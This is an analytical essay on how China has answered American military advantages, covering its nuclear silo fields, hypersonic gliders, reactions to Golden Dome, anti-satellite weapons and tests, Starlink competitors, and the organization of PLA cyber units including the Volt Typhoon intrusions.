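China kept looking for ways to evade American missile defenses. By 2015 it had tested gliding warheads, and a PLA textbook was recommending them for getting nuclear warheads past defenses. The first glider it is known to have fielded, on the medium-range DF-17, appears to be a conventional weapon for use in Asia. In July 2021 China tested a glider on a fractional orbital bombardment system. The weapon flew about 40,000 kilometers in more than 100 minutes and came close to its target. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) cites a Defense Intelligence Agency projection that China could have 60 such systems by 2035.

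A much larger change began in March 2020, when China started building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. Outside analysts found the fields on satellite images and made them public in 2021. They hold 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Another 30 silos elsewhere, for DF-5s, bring the total to 350. That is more silos than Russia has for intercontinental missiles, and equal to about three-quarters of the entire American intercontinental missile force.

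After two decades of putting missiles on trucks, China has gone back to silos. Silos are easy to locate, but a large number of them is difficult to attack. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 desert silos, it would need 640, about two-fifths of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty with Russia allowed until it expired in February 2026. It might also have to hit all the silos without knowing which are empty. The fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so an attack on them would probably have to be nuclear.

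A silo also lets a crew fire quickly. China had probably put five early warning satellites in orbit by early 2025, and the Pentagon believes China intends to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. In a 2021 exercise, officers told a launch unit that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues caution that such drills might mean only that China wants to be able to fire quickly in a crisis.

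The buildup has not gone smoothly. According to American intelligence, corruption left some silos with lids that would not open properly, and in 2023 Xi removed the missile force's top two officers. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no evidence of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though this doesn't rule it out.

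China has an estimated 620 nuclear warheads in 2026 and apparently stores nearly all of them away from their missiles. This estimate depends on the assumption that China has produced many warheads for missiles it is still fielding. The Pentagon reported that production slowed in 2024 but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It has stopped repeating its earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, considers a slowdown implausible while China is loading silos and enlarging its warhead factories. He suspects that the reported slowdown reflects Chinese disinformation or bias in the bureaucracy. His argument about the factories is somewhat persuasive, but he offers no direct evidence of deception.

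Analysts also disagree about China's submarines. On July 6, 2026, one of them fired a missile more than 7,000 kilometers into the Pacific. Weitz argues in *China's Nuclear Coming of Age* that the test confirms China can probably hit North America from waters near its own coast. Kristensen and colleagues believe the missile was the older JL-2, which could reach Alaska from those waters but not the continental United States. China also has a longer-range successor, the JL-3, so Weitz may be right about the submarine force even if this test used a JL-2.

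Only the decoys, gliders and orbital weapons are asymmetric counters. The silo fields, early warning satellites and quick launches emulate what the United States and Russia have done for decades. China has also worked on its own missile defenses. According to Roberts, the Central Military Commission approved a ten-year development program in the mid-1990s, and China has since tested an interceptor against an intermediate-range target. It has not announced plans for a national shield.

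### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger American missile defense system, now called Golden Dome. Existing homeland defenses were officially meant for attacks by countries such as North Korea and Iran, but Golden Dome would also have to defend against China and Russia. Its most ambitious part is a fleet of orbiting interceptors that would hit a missile within a few minutes of launch, while its engines are still burning. Because the missile would not yet have released its warheads and decoys, one carrying several warheads would be no harder to stop than one carrying a single warhead.

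Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race* reports an American Enterprise Institute estimate that 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of any point, or one for every 950 in orbit. At that ratio, the fleet of 7,800 that the Congressional Budget Office assumed would allow about eight shots at missiles launched together from one place, but the Yumen field alone has 120 silos.

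The budget office estimated that the whole program would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, estimates $185 billion and says the office is not pricing what he is building. The Pentagon has already awarded contracts for the orbiting interceptors.

Chinese officials objected to Golden Dome at once. In May 2025 the Foreign Ministry said it was "seriously concerned," and a military spokesman likened the program to opening Pandora's box. Xi and Putin issued a long joint statement that month. *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) compares it with their brief complaints of earlier years. The two leaders accused Washington of seeking the ability to strike their nuclear forces first and then intercept the "radically weakened" retaliation. China had the same worry in 1999, when its nuclear force was many times smaller.

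Many Chinese analysts doubt that Golden Dome will work. According to *Golden Dome for America*, a CSIS survey of Chinese and Russian reactions, they cite weak American industry, probable cost overruns, the national debt and quarrels with allies over who will pay. Some question whether the program will outlast Trump. In an article on a Chinese state website, one writer asked whether Golden Dome was a real threat or a "paper tiger." The writer cited an estimate by American physicists that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles would take 16,000 interceptors, but also cited a much more optimistic former American official, and concluded that Golden Dome would be destabilizing either way.

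These doubts may not make China build less. Chinese analysts see the program as proof of American hostility whether or not it succeeds, and once the United States has spent years on it, stopping may be hard. The analysts have been vague about what China should do. The CSIS survey predicts that Beijing will continue its buildup and put more effort into gliders and orbital weapons, which it was already developing. China's anti-satellite weapons could also threaten the orbiting interceptors. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that even an imperfect defense could push China beyond its current plans, because planners have to allow for a bad case.

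Golden Dome can't have caused the buildup so far, since China began digging the silos almost five years before Trump's order. Chinese leaders will probably think it shows they were right to start.

### What drove the buildup

No published document explains why China decided to build the silos, who proposed them or when. Kristensen and colleagues think China had several reasons, including the missiles' survival, American missile defense, readiness and prestige.

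The evidence that American missile defense drove China's buildup comes from what the Chinese have written and said. The PLA's 2013 textbook on strategy gave American defenses as the main reason for having more intercontinental missiles, and in 2014 experts mentioned them more often than any other threat. But those defenses were too small to explain the scale of the buildup. The most demanding rule from those years called for 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors. It had 44, so China needed only 144 missiles, and the Pentagon now estimates that it has 400. Chinese planners might answer that they had to prepare for the defenses the United States could build later, and Golden Dome makes that answer more convincing.

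American conventional weapons and sensors better explain why China chose silos. A missile on a truck survives by hiding, and it loses that protection if satellites and aircraft can track it. Most of the Chinese experts of 2014 thought this problem was still some way off, but they said that the PLA's nuclear planners already expected both conventional strike and missile defense to affect the size of the arsenal. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), from the American research center CNA, finds growing doubt in Chinese writings from 2017 to 2022 that China could still deter an attack. American policy gave some grounds for that doubt. Brookings (2019) points out that Washington has never accepted mutual vulnerability with China and has sought ways to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack.

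A third explanation is that Xi wants political leverage. On this view, a bigger arsenal would make Washington more cautious in a crisis over Taiwan and more willing to treat China as an equal. Weitz lists global status among Beijing's aims, along with deterrence and control over escalation in a war. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review warned that China could use its new forces for coercion. Such a motive would explain why China has built more than it seems to need for retaliation, but the evidence for it is mostly inference from the size of the force. Xi had led China for more than seven years before work on the silos began, so his ambitions alone don't explain the timing.

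The people who shape nuclear policy may have changed as well. Party leaders and civilian scientists traditionally kept the arsenal small, and foreign scholars learned much of what they knew from experts close to that tradition. If Xi now listens more to officers, or to very few people, those experts would have been poor guides to his plans. The missile force became a full military service about four years before the silo work began, which is consistent with officers having gained influence, but there is no direct evidence that they pressed for the silos. Xi's purge of the force's leaders came in 2023, too late to have influenced the decision.

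The first two explanations probably account for most of what China has built, but the speed and scale of the buildup suggest that a political motive is also possible. A force that leveled off around 1,000 warheads would still be consistent with a cautious version of assured retaliation, and even the old projection of 1,500 was less than half of the American stockpile. If China keeps building toward American numbers, the buildup will be much harder to explain without Xi's wish for status or leverage.

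## American use of space and China's anti-satellite weapons

American forces depended heavily on satellites long before Golden Dome. China responded by building its own military satellites and developing weapons to attack American ones. Fiona Cunningham's research dates the decision to build these weapons to about ten years after the 1991 Gulf War, though many accounts say that Beijing saw the value of such attacks as soon as it watched that war.

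### What American forces use satellites for

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of about 30 satellites that broadcast their positions and the exact time. A receiver that picks up four of them can calculate where it is from small differences in when the signals arrive. In the 1991 Gulf War, GPS helped coalition troops cross a desert with few landmarks. By 1999 it was guiding bombs, including those that hit China's embassy in Belgrade. Communications satellites carry orders and video across oceans. Spy satellites find targets by photographing them or picking up their radio signals, then photograph the results of an attack to show whether it worked.

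Until recently the United States did much of this with a small number of large satellites, which Cunningham described to ChinaTalk as "big juicy targets." Each took years to build, so the United States could not have replaced many during a war. An enemy with good radar can also predict where a satellite will be. A country with four satellites of one type loses a quarter of that capability each time one is destroyed. China expected to fight near its own coast, where it could fall back on cables, aircraft and ground radar, while American forces thousands of kilometers from home had fewer alternatives.

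### A decision ten years after the Gulf War

The PLA's main lesson about space from the Gulf War was that it needed satellites too. To fight as the Americans had, it would have to use them to guide its weapons and check what those weapons had destroyed. Cunningham finds that China began to think about attacking satellites only in the late 1990s, after the Taiwan Strait crisis. She infers from Jiang Zemin's speeches that he approved anti-satellite weapons between late 2000 and late 2002, during China's search for leverage after the embassy bombing.

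According to Grego (2019), *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs*, China began research in the 1980s on hit-to-kill technology, which destroys a target by colliding with it, so it could have started developing anti-satellite weapons earlier than it did. If the Gulf War alone had persuaded China's leaders to develop these weapons, they would probably have put serious money into this research in the early 1990s.

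Anti-satellite weapons suited what China's leaders wanted after 1999. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Cunningham said that PLA writers on space were the most explicit in recommending a substitute for nuclear threats. They considered a threat to attack satellites more believable than a nuclear threat because such an attack would be flexible, hit military targets and not directly kill anyone.

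Other events in those two years besides the embassy bombing could have influenced the decision, however. In January 2001 an American commission that Donald Rumsfeld had chaired called for "means of negating satellite threats," including ways to destroy satellites. The American spy plane and the Chinese fighter collided that April. Cunningham herself says that China wanted to hinder the American military's long-term aim of controlling space. China's leaders may therefore have been reacting to American plans for space weapons as well as to a crisis that had exposed their weakness.

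### Lasers, jammers and maneuvering satellites

A photographic spy satellite is essentially a large telescope pointed at the ground. A ground-based laser can swamp its sensor with light, as the sun does to a camera. The sensor usually recovers once the satellite moves on, though a powerful enough laser can damage it permanently. Lasers can't blind a radar satellite in this way, and thick cloud blocks the beam.

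Cunningham says that China dazzled an American spy satellite around 2005. Donald Kerr, the head of the US agency that runs these satellites, made a slightly weaker claim in 2006. According to SpaceNews, he said that China had used a ground-based laser to "illuminate" an American satellite, apparently as a weapons test. The purpose is uncertain, because a laser can also measure a satellite's distance. This is still the closest China is known to have come to using an anti-satellite weapon against the United States. There is no sign that it was trying to permanently disable the satellite.

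Jamming attacks the radio link instead of the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometers from a receiver is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so at equal transmitting power its signal would arrive about a million times stronger. Military receivers use special signals and antennas to resist jamming, but they have to overcome this large difference in strength. A jammer affects only the area around it, and the effect ends when the operator switches it off or the enemy destroys it.

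China has also developed satellites that can approach others in orbit, and in 2022 one of them towed another Chinese satellite into a different orbit. A country can use the same skill to remove its own dead satellites or an enemy's working ones. *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes other ways for one satellite to attack another, such as spraying its lenses and solar panels, jamming it from close by or crashing into it. When several Chinese satellites surrounded another one, American officers described it as "dogfighting." According to the Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025), China may also have launched a satellite to practice jamming in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

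### The missile test of January 2007

On January 11, 2007, China destroyed one of its own aging weather satellites, the Fengyun-1C, at an altitude of 865 kilometers with a missile launched from its Xichang space center. The missile, which American analysts call the SC-19, climbed to the satellite's path without entering orbit and released a small vehicle that steered itself into a nearly head-on collision.

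The vehicle needed no explosives because a satellite at that height travels at about 7.4 kilometers per second, and at that speed a kilogram of metal carries more than six times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. The satellite covers a kilometer in less than a seventh of a second, so the vehicle had to reach it at almost exactly the right moment.

Experts disagreed about how impressive the test was. *Punching the U.S. Military's "Soft Ribs"* (Tellis, 2007) called it a "stunning demonstration" and considered it technically remarkable. *Assessing China's ASAT program* (Ball, 2007) described the system as "fairly primitive." The interception was difficult, but the United States had already destroyed a satellite in 1985 with a missile launched from an F-15 fighter.

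The collision created 3,536 pieces of debris larger than 10 centimeters, according to Brian Weeden, who studied China's tests for the Secure World Foundation. Many will stay in orbit for decades. The European Space Agency says any piece of that size would destroy a spacecraft it hit. The collision produced about half of the 6,904 pieces that the foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) attributes to all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests.

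China has not destroyed another satellite in any known test since, but it has kept working on the missiles. Weeden counted at least ten tests from 2005 to 2023 and thought the weapon for low orbits was probably mature. China described a January 2010 test as a missile defense interception, which uses much of the same technology. A launch in May 2013 probably tested a weapon that could reach much higher, according to Air Force Magazine's *Report Claims China Space Launch Was ASAT Weapon Test*. This weapon would be able to reach GPS and geostationary satellites, though Weeden still regarded it as experimental ten years later.

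### Was the test a message to Washington?

Many American analysts saw the 2007 test as a message. Tellis saw it as part of an effort to exploit the weak points of a stronger military. The title of his paper echoes a July 2000 Chinese magazine article on America's "soft ribs," which American analysts often cited as a guide to what China's leaders thought. Other analysts suggested that Beijing wanted to force Washington to negotiate limits on space weapons.

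Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, went to China several times in 2007 and talked to people who knew the program. They heard a different story. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (2007) summarizes a talk in which they set it out:

- Chinese engineers had been following American and Soviet anti-satellite work since 1971, and China began serious development in the early 1980s.
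- The program was short of money until the Belgrade bombing, after which China increased defense spending across the board.
- The test took place in 2007 because the technology was ready by then.
- The leaders did not foresee the foreign reaction. They had probably heard that the debris would increase the risk to any one satellite by about 1 percent, which did not sound like much to the engineers. How much the total amount of debris would increase was probably not part of the advice.

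Kulacki and Lewis also thought that the "soft ribs" argument relied on poor sources, many of them articles by graduate students in minor journals. But Chinese interest in anti-satellite technology was broad and long-standing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Technology in Chinese Open-Source Publications* found journal articles by 957 lead authors at 328 institutions. One of the earliest, from 1971, only summarized an American aviation magazine's coverage of lasers.

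Beijing's behavior after the test fits this account. The Foreign Ministry did not confirm the test until January 23, when it said the test was not aimed at any country. A government that wanted to send a threat or open negotiations would presumably have had a statement ready. The silence led Mulvenon, in *Rogue Warriors?*, to ask how well civilians were overseeing the PLA. Saunders and Lutes, in *China’s ASAT Test*, thought that senior leaders had almost certainly approved the program, but that secrecy may have kept the agencies involved from preparing together. Beijing also had some reason to expect a mild response. The United States had detected tests of the missile in 2005 and 2006, but the Bush administration had decided not to protest before the test that hit its target.

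The account also has weaknesses. Kulacki and Lewis could not name the people they spoke to, and officials who regretted the test had a reason to describe it as a technical project that got out of hand. An engineer may also know how a weapon was developed without knowing why the party's leaders funded it. Kulacki and Lewis acknowledged that they did not know whether the test was aimed at the United States. When a newspaper reported that they saw no proof of a threat, Lewis (2007), in *Yes, Virginia, ASATs Are Threatening*, denied that they had said this.

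Much of this is compatible with Cunningham's account. Kulacki and Lewis explain where the weapon came from and why China tested it when it did. Cunningham explains why China's leaders decided, four to six years before the test, to invest in it. Both accounts include the Belgrade bombing among the reasons for that decision. They differ over whether the extra money had a specific purpose. Cunningham's view that it did is more convincing, because China was developing lasers and jammers at the same time and the United States was the only likely opponent that depended so much on satellites. The claim that China timed the test to send Washington a message has much less support.

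In February 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The draft would not have stopped either country from building or testing missiles like the SC-19, because they are based on the ground. The United States rejected the proposal.

### BeiDou and the cost of owning satellites

China's attempt to copy GPS began before the Gulf War. In 1983 Chen Fangyun, the radio engineer who later helped start the 863 program, proposed a navigation system that needed only two satellites. A user's device would send a signal through them to a ground station, which would calculate the user's position and send it back. The system would be cheap, but the station could serve only a limited number of users, and a soldier who transmitted a signal might reveal where he was.

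The Chinese government approved the project, called BeiDou after the Big Dipper, in 1994 and launched the first two satellites in 2000. Later generations work like GPS and do not require users to transmit a signal. BeiDou served the Asia-Pacific region from the end of 2012 and the whole world from 2020, 25 years after GPS became fully operational. Emulating GPS was slow, but an asymmetric counter could not have replaced it. The American military runs GPS and could deny China its use in a war, so the PLA needed another way to guide its missiles.

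China has also built large satellites that make good targets. One is an optical satellite in geostationary orbit, which Cunningham says can watch the same region continuously. That would help the PLA find American aircraft carriers.

As China used space more, it had more to lose from a war there. Cunningham finds that this made its plans for anti-satellite weapons more cautious than its plans for conventional missiles. PLA writers consistently said that China should keep hostilities in space limited. They described a series of steps that began with revealing a weapon or moving a satellite as a warning. Since about 2020, Chinese strategists have worried more that a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war. For example, a country that loses its early warning satellites might think a nuclear attack is coming.

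### Starlink and the American reply

In May 2019 the American company SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of Starlink, which provides internet access from low orbit. *How China's space weapons could threaten America* (Cook, 2026) reports that SpaceX now operates more than two-thirds of the roughly 16,000 active satellites in low orbit. If China fired 100 missiles at SpaceX's satellites and every one hit, it would destroy less than 1 percent of the fleet, and each missile would probably cost more than the satellite it destroyed. The debris would also endanger China's own satellites and astronauts.

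The US government has adopted the same idea for its military satellites. The Pentagon created the Space Development Agency in 2019 to build networks of hundreds of small satellites for communications and missile tracking, and the agency that runs American spy satellites began launching its own large network in 2024. Cunningham expects this change to make China's anti-satellite weapons less effective, since they would have seriously damaged a fleet made up of a few very capable satellites.

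The Chinese weapons gave the Pentagon a strong reason to make this change, and SpaceX made it affordable by reusing its rockets to launch thousands of Starlink satellites. Starlink took away much of the value of China's missile, even though SpaceX built it to sell internet connections and nobody had designed it as a defense against the missile.

The loss is only partial. When Cunningham said in March 2025 that the United States was now deploying smaller satellites, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, interjected, "Or haven't yet." The United States still has only a few of its most advanced spy satellites, and Cook's experts say losing those could be far more serious than losing a Starlink satellite. GPS has only about 30 satellites. A larger network also does less to protect against jamming, which can block a receiver from getting signals from many satellites at once.

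Cunningham thinks the American effort partly vindicates China's choice of anti-satellite weapons, because they forced Washington to rethink its satellite networks. But Chinese strategists now worry about those networks, America's own anti-satellite weapons, and the help the Pentagon gets from commercial space companies.

China's response to Starlink has again included diplomacy, copying and a search for weak points. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. In 2022 researchers at a PLA institute in Beijing called in a technical journal for ways to disable Starlink satellites and disrupt the whole network, but nothing suggests that China's leaders considered attacking Starlink to stop its growth.

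Emulation has been the most expensive part of China's response. In September 2020, 16 months after SpaceX's first large launch, China registered plans for almost 13,000 satellites. A state company is building this network, Guowang ("national network"), and a company backed by the city of Shanghai is building another, Qianfan ("thousand sails"). Both began large-scale launches in 2024. China had started planning much sooner than it had in response to GPS, but it lacked reusable rockets like SpaceX's when it began launching. It must still be far behind its plans, since all operators other than SpaceX combined have only about 5,000 active satellites in low orbit.

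### Weapons in orbit

In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit. *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (Baptista, 2026) reported that China urged the United States to stop its military buildup in space. In late October China tested an orbital weapon of its own.

Most of what is known about the Chinese test comes from four anonymous sources in a Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). One source said the device was part of a system for attacking another satellite with a missile or other projectile. The test did not create a dangerous cloud of debris. The Pentagon confirmed that it knew of a test, but the Chinese embassy in Washington said that it was not aware of one and that China opposed putting weapons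 in space.

The test came only weeks after Meink's announcement, but it can hardly have been just a response to it. Two of the sources said China had launched the device several months earlier, and developing it must have taken much longer. China may have known about the American weapons before Meink disclosed them, or the United States may have announced them because it had seen the Chinese launch. Trevithick and Altman say it is unknown whether the launch influenced the announcement.

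In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned that China could have lasers or other directed-energy weapons in orbit by the end of the decade. It also said China has several ground-based lasers that can already disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted a military commentator who accused Washington of exaggerating the danger to justify its own buildup. China's earlier weapons were mostly asymmetric counters to the United States, which relied on satellites more than China did. Its newer ones look more like emulation, since both countries are now testing weapons in orbit and building large satellite networks.

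## American cyber power and China's cyber forces

The American lead in cyber operations was harder for Beijing to see than a missile shield or a bombing campaign because Washington kept the operations secret. China learned of the most important ones from security researchers and a leak. Chinese officers studied cyber warfare through most of the 1990s but did little about it. After the 1999 embassy bombing, the PLA sought leverage by developing anti-satellite weapons and building units for cyber attack and espionage. It built these units quickly and with little coordination. From about 2010, China's leaders tightened control over them because China had itself become easy to attack.

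### Virus weapons on paper

PLA researchers began studying what they called "computer virus weapons" after the Gulf War. By 1992 a PLA journal on foreign militaries was reporting that the United States was developing such weapons for use against civilian as well as military targets, but China did not try to match the American effort.

Cunningham's general explanation for such delays is less convincing for cyberattacks than for missiles. The explanation is that China had the technology but no crisis had yet exposed a leverage deficit. In the early 1990s, however, China was only beginning to connect to the internet, and it had so few computers that it felt safe from attack. The PLA also had little to practice with. Together, these conditions explain the delay more simply, at least until the middle of the decade.

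### Rapid growth after 1999

The PLA groups that studied the Kosovo war saw that Serbian hackers had defaced NATO web pages. The attacks were crude, but Cunningham told ChinaTalk that they showed the PLA how quickly and cheaply a weaker side could make trouble for an advanced military and society. That was a lot to infer from defaced web pages, which do not stop air strikes.

Jiang Zemin approved the development of offensive cyber capabilities in 2000, and in December 2002 he told the CMC to invest heavily in information warfare. Cunningham says that everyone important in the PLA then entered the field. This produced a collection of attack and espionage units that nobody coordinated. Some operators could choose targets without approval from top leaders.

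*Great Power Offensive Cyber Campaigns* (2022), from the London research institute IISS, dates the start of China's large-scale cyber espionage to 2003. So China went from a decision to major operations in about three years, compared with about 14 for the anti-ship missile. But stealing files is easier than shutting down a power grid, so this speed is better evidence of China's ability to spy than of its ability to attack.

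The PLA's reasoning in these years resembled the "weapon of the weak" view described in *On the Asymmetric Advantages of Cyberwarfare*, a study of Western and Chinese debates. This view assumes that cyberattacks are cheap, that advanced countries are more vulnerable because they depend more on networks, and that an attacker can achieve important results with cyberattacks alone. Skeptics reply that a serious attack takes a lot of money and skill, that rich countries can afford better defenses, and that the damage is temporary unless conventional forces exploit it. If the skeptics are right, cyberattacks mostly help the stronger side. Any advantage China had from depending less on networks would also be temporary, because it was connecting its own economy and armed forces to them as fast as it could.

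### Tighter control from about 2010

By about 2010 China's leaders had seen that China was itself vulnerable to cyberattacks, so they would be "throwing stones from a glass house," as Cunningham puts it. They also risked retaliation for attacks they had not ordered. Around 2012 the PLA began a series of meetings to review its cyber operations, which took about two years. Participants said the PLA had made progress but that everyone was "fighting their own war." They worried that careless operations would harm the national interest, but still wanted to use cyberattacks for leverage.

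Several American and allied actions may have influenced this change. The earliest was Stuxnet, malicious code that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and security researchers exposed it in 2010. Cunningham says that around then China's leaders observed other countries using cyber operations for military effect, and Stuxnet was the most prominent example. Its timing fits the change in China well, but China's leaders could have drawn a similar lesson from Russia's cyberattacks during its 2008 war with Georgia.

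US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for these operations, also began work in 2010. China's defense white paper that year was its first strategic document to mention cyberspace, according to *PLA Cyber*, a US Air Force briefing from the China Aerospace Studies Institute. The white paper noted that "some powers" were improving their cyber operations, and it mentioned missile defense and prompt global strike in the same sentence, so it was evidently referring to the United States. This shows that Beijing noticed the American buildup, but not that it reorganized the PLA because of it.

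Two embarrassments followed in 2013. In February the American security company Mandiant exposed Unit 61398, one of the PLA's most secretive espionage teams. *The Strategic Implications of China’s Weak Cyber Defences* says the company had broken into the unit's systems and reportedly obtained video from inside its operations center. In June Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had penetrated Chinese systems on a large scale. He also leaked a secret 2012 order in which President Barack Obama told American agencies to identify foreign targets of national importance and prepare the means to attack them.

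Snowden's disclosures seem to have strongly affected China's civilian defenses. In 2014 the party set up a leading group on cybersecurity, and Xi declared that China should become a "cyber power." Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy* compares two Chinese military texts and finds that the later one, from 2015, cites Prism, an American surveillance program Snowden revealed, and adds "counter-reconnaissance" to the PLA's tasks. But the disclosures can't have prompted the PLA's review, which had begun about a year earlier. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how hacking might lead to war, found no detailed evidence of how the Chinese government responded to the intrusions Snowden revealed.

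In May 2014 the United States indicted several PLA officers for stealing business secrets, and it later threatened sanctions. PLA hacking of American companies declined, but Cunningham thinks Washington was "pushing on an open door," because the largest drops that the security company FireEye recorded coincided with CMC meetings on Xi's military reforms. Top leaders also seem not to have authorized the thefts, which gave Xi his own reason to stop them. American pressure reinforced the change, but its effect is hard to separate from that of reforms Xi wanted anyway.

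The evidence therefore points most strongly to a general cause, China's growing dependence on networks. The American actions made the danger vivid and may have sped up the decision.

Xi did not give up cyberattacks in response. In a 2016 speech, he said that China's offensive and defensive capabilities must be symmetrical with those of its rivals, which is a call for emulation. Chinese experts have continued to study American policy closely. After US Cyber Command published a more aggressive strategy in 2018, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science pointed to its emphasis on preemption, and a former PLA colonel warned of an arms race.

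### The Strategic Support Force

At the end of 2015 Xi created the Strategic Support Force, which brought together cyber units from across the PLA and took over space operations, electronic warfare and psychological warfare. The idea was that a modern force fights with information, so the people who collect it, transmit it and deny it to the enemy should work together. This differed from the American arrangement, in which US Cyber Command did not run satellites.

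Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024. Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, calls this the only time Xi has overturned one of his own military reforms. The PLA gave no reason. John Costello and Joe McReynolds suggest that the force may have been a temporary home for young space and cyber units, or that corruption hastened its end. Wuthnow doubts both explanations. The PLA had never set up a major headquarters as a transitional arrangement, and it kept the missile force despite much worse corruption. He thinks the Strategic Support Force had become a nuisance. Its space and cyber units went on doing the same work in the same places with little coordination, and the extra layer of management made it harder for Xi to see what they were doing. The force may have failed to keep Xi informed about the program behind the Chinese spy balloon that drifted across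 the United States in February 2023.

Three forces now report directly to the CMC in its place:

- The Cyberspace Force carries out cyberattacks and electronic warfare.
- The Aerospace Force operates in space and can attack satellites.
- The Information Support Force runs and defends the PLA's own networks, and probably provides navigation and mapping.

Analysts disagree about the rank of China's space and cyber forces. Wuthnow places them one level below the PLA's theater commands, which would make it easier for a theater commander to borrow their units. The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) puts them on the same level as the theater commands.

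The new structure gives Xi more direct control, but Wuthnow points out that Xi is only a part-time chairman and probably lacks the expertise to supervise these forces himself. In early 2025 the commission was already short of members who understood the technology, and it has since shrunk to two people. The Cyberspace Force could end up more independent than Xi intended, which is the problem he set out to solve a decade ago.

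### Espionage as a way of catching up

Much of the hacking in the 2000s was espionage unrelated to fighting. In 2004 PLA hackers broke into the networks of NASA, the weapons maker Lockheed Martin and Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons. Cyber espionage lets a state collect many foreign designs at little risk.

How much this helped the PLA is uncertain. *Chinese Cyber Espionage*, Ellis's master's thesis on Chinese naval and air modernization, concludes that hacking complemented other methods and was not the critical force behind the PLA's progress. That is plausible, because a complex weapon also requires factories, materials and experienced engineers, which stolen files do not provide. When China began launching its answer to Starlink, it had been spying on American aerospace companies for two decades and still lacked a reusable rocket like SpaceX's. Hacking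 probably helps more when a country already has skilled engineers and is missing particular details.

After 2014 the PLA concentrated on military targets, and other hackers took over industrial espionage in fields that mattered to Beijing. Under Xi, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has gained responsibility for cyber espionage. American indictments and threats of sanctions thus mainly changed who did the stealing.

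China has become better at hacking. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes the country as a world leader in exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let hackers in. Chinese researchers stopped entering international hacking contests in 2018, and Chinese law requires them to report the flaws they discover to a government ministry. In 2025, investigators reported that the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon had broken into more than 200 targets in over 80 countries, including the systems of several U.S. congressional committees.

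### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft disclosed a different kind of campaign, which it called Volt Typhoon. Chinese hackers had broken into American infrastructure through routers and other common equipment. Later reports listed ports, water utilities and airports among the targets. Microsoft said the hackers were "living off the land," which means using software already on the victim's network so that there is little malware to detect.

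American officials concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt water utilities, because a water utility has few secrets worth stealing. Slashdot's *WSJ Says China 'Acknowledged Its Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks'* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that these officials believed China wanted a foothold from which its army could quickly cause damage.

Such preparation has to start early. A country can build and test a missile on its own territory, but it has to develop much of a cyberattack inside the enemy's network. The attackers must find a way in, move from one machine to another, gain administrator privileges and stay hidden. They also need to learn how the particular system works, because code that could destroy Iran's centrifuges would have been useless against North Korea's. Russian hackers spent a long time studying Ukrainian power companies' networks before cutting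 off electricity to hundreds of thousands of people in 2015 and 2016. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* concludes that an attacker who doesn't begin this work until a crisis will almost certainly be too late.

In a 2015 book, several PLA authors wrote that an effective cyberattack needs ample preparation and "is not a decision that one makes as the situation requires." The Academy of Military Science's 2013 textbook on strategy explains that spying and attacking use essentially the same methods, and that an operator can switch between them by pressing a key. China publicly denied involvement in hacking, and according to Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, its officials usually blamed Volt Typhoon on a criminal group.

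Chinese officials came closer to admitting the intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported four months later that the Chinese delegation had linked them to growing American support for Taiwan. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the report's description of the official's remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous," though most of the Americans present understood them as a tacit admission and a warning. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the public knows of the remarks mainly through the American side's interpretation. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the report.

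### A threat or preparation for war

No public evidence shows that China has used this access to break anything. But planting the means to disable a rival's water supply in peacetime is itself aggressive, so it would be odd to call this restraint. It is harder to tell whether China intends to frighten Washington with the access or to use it.

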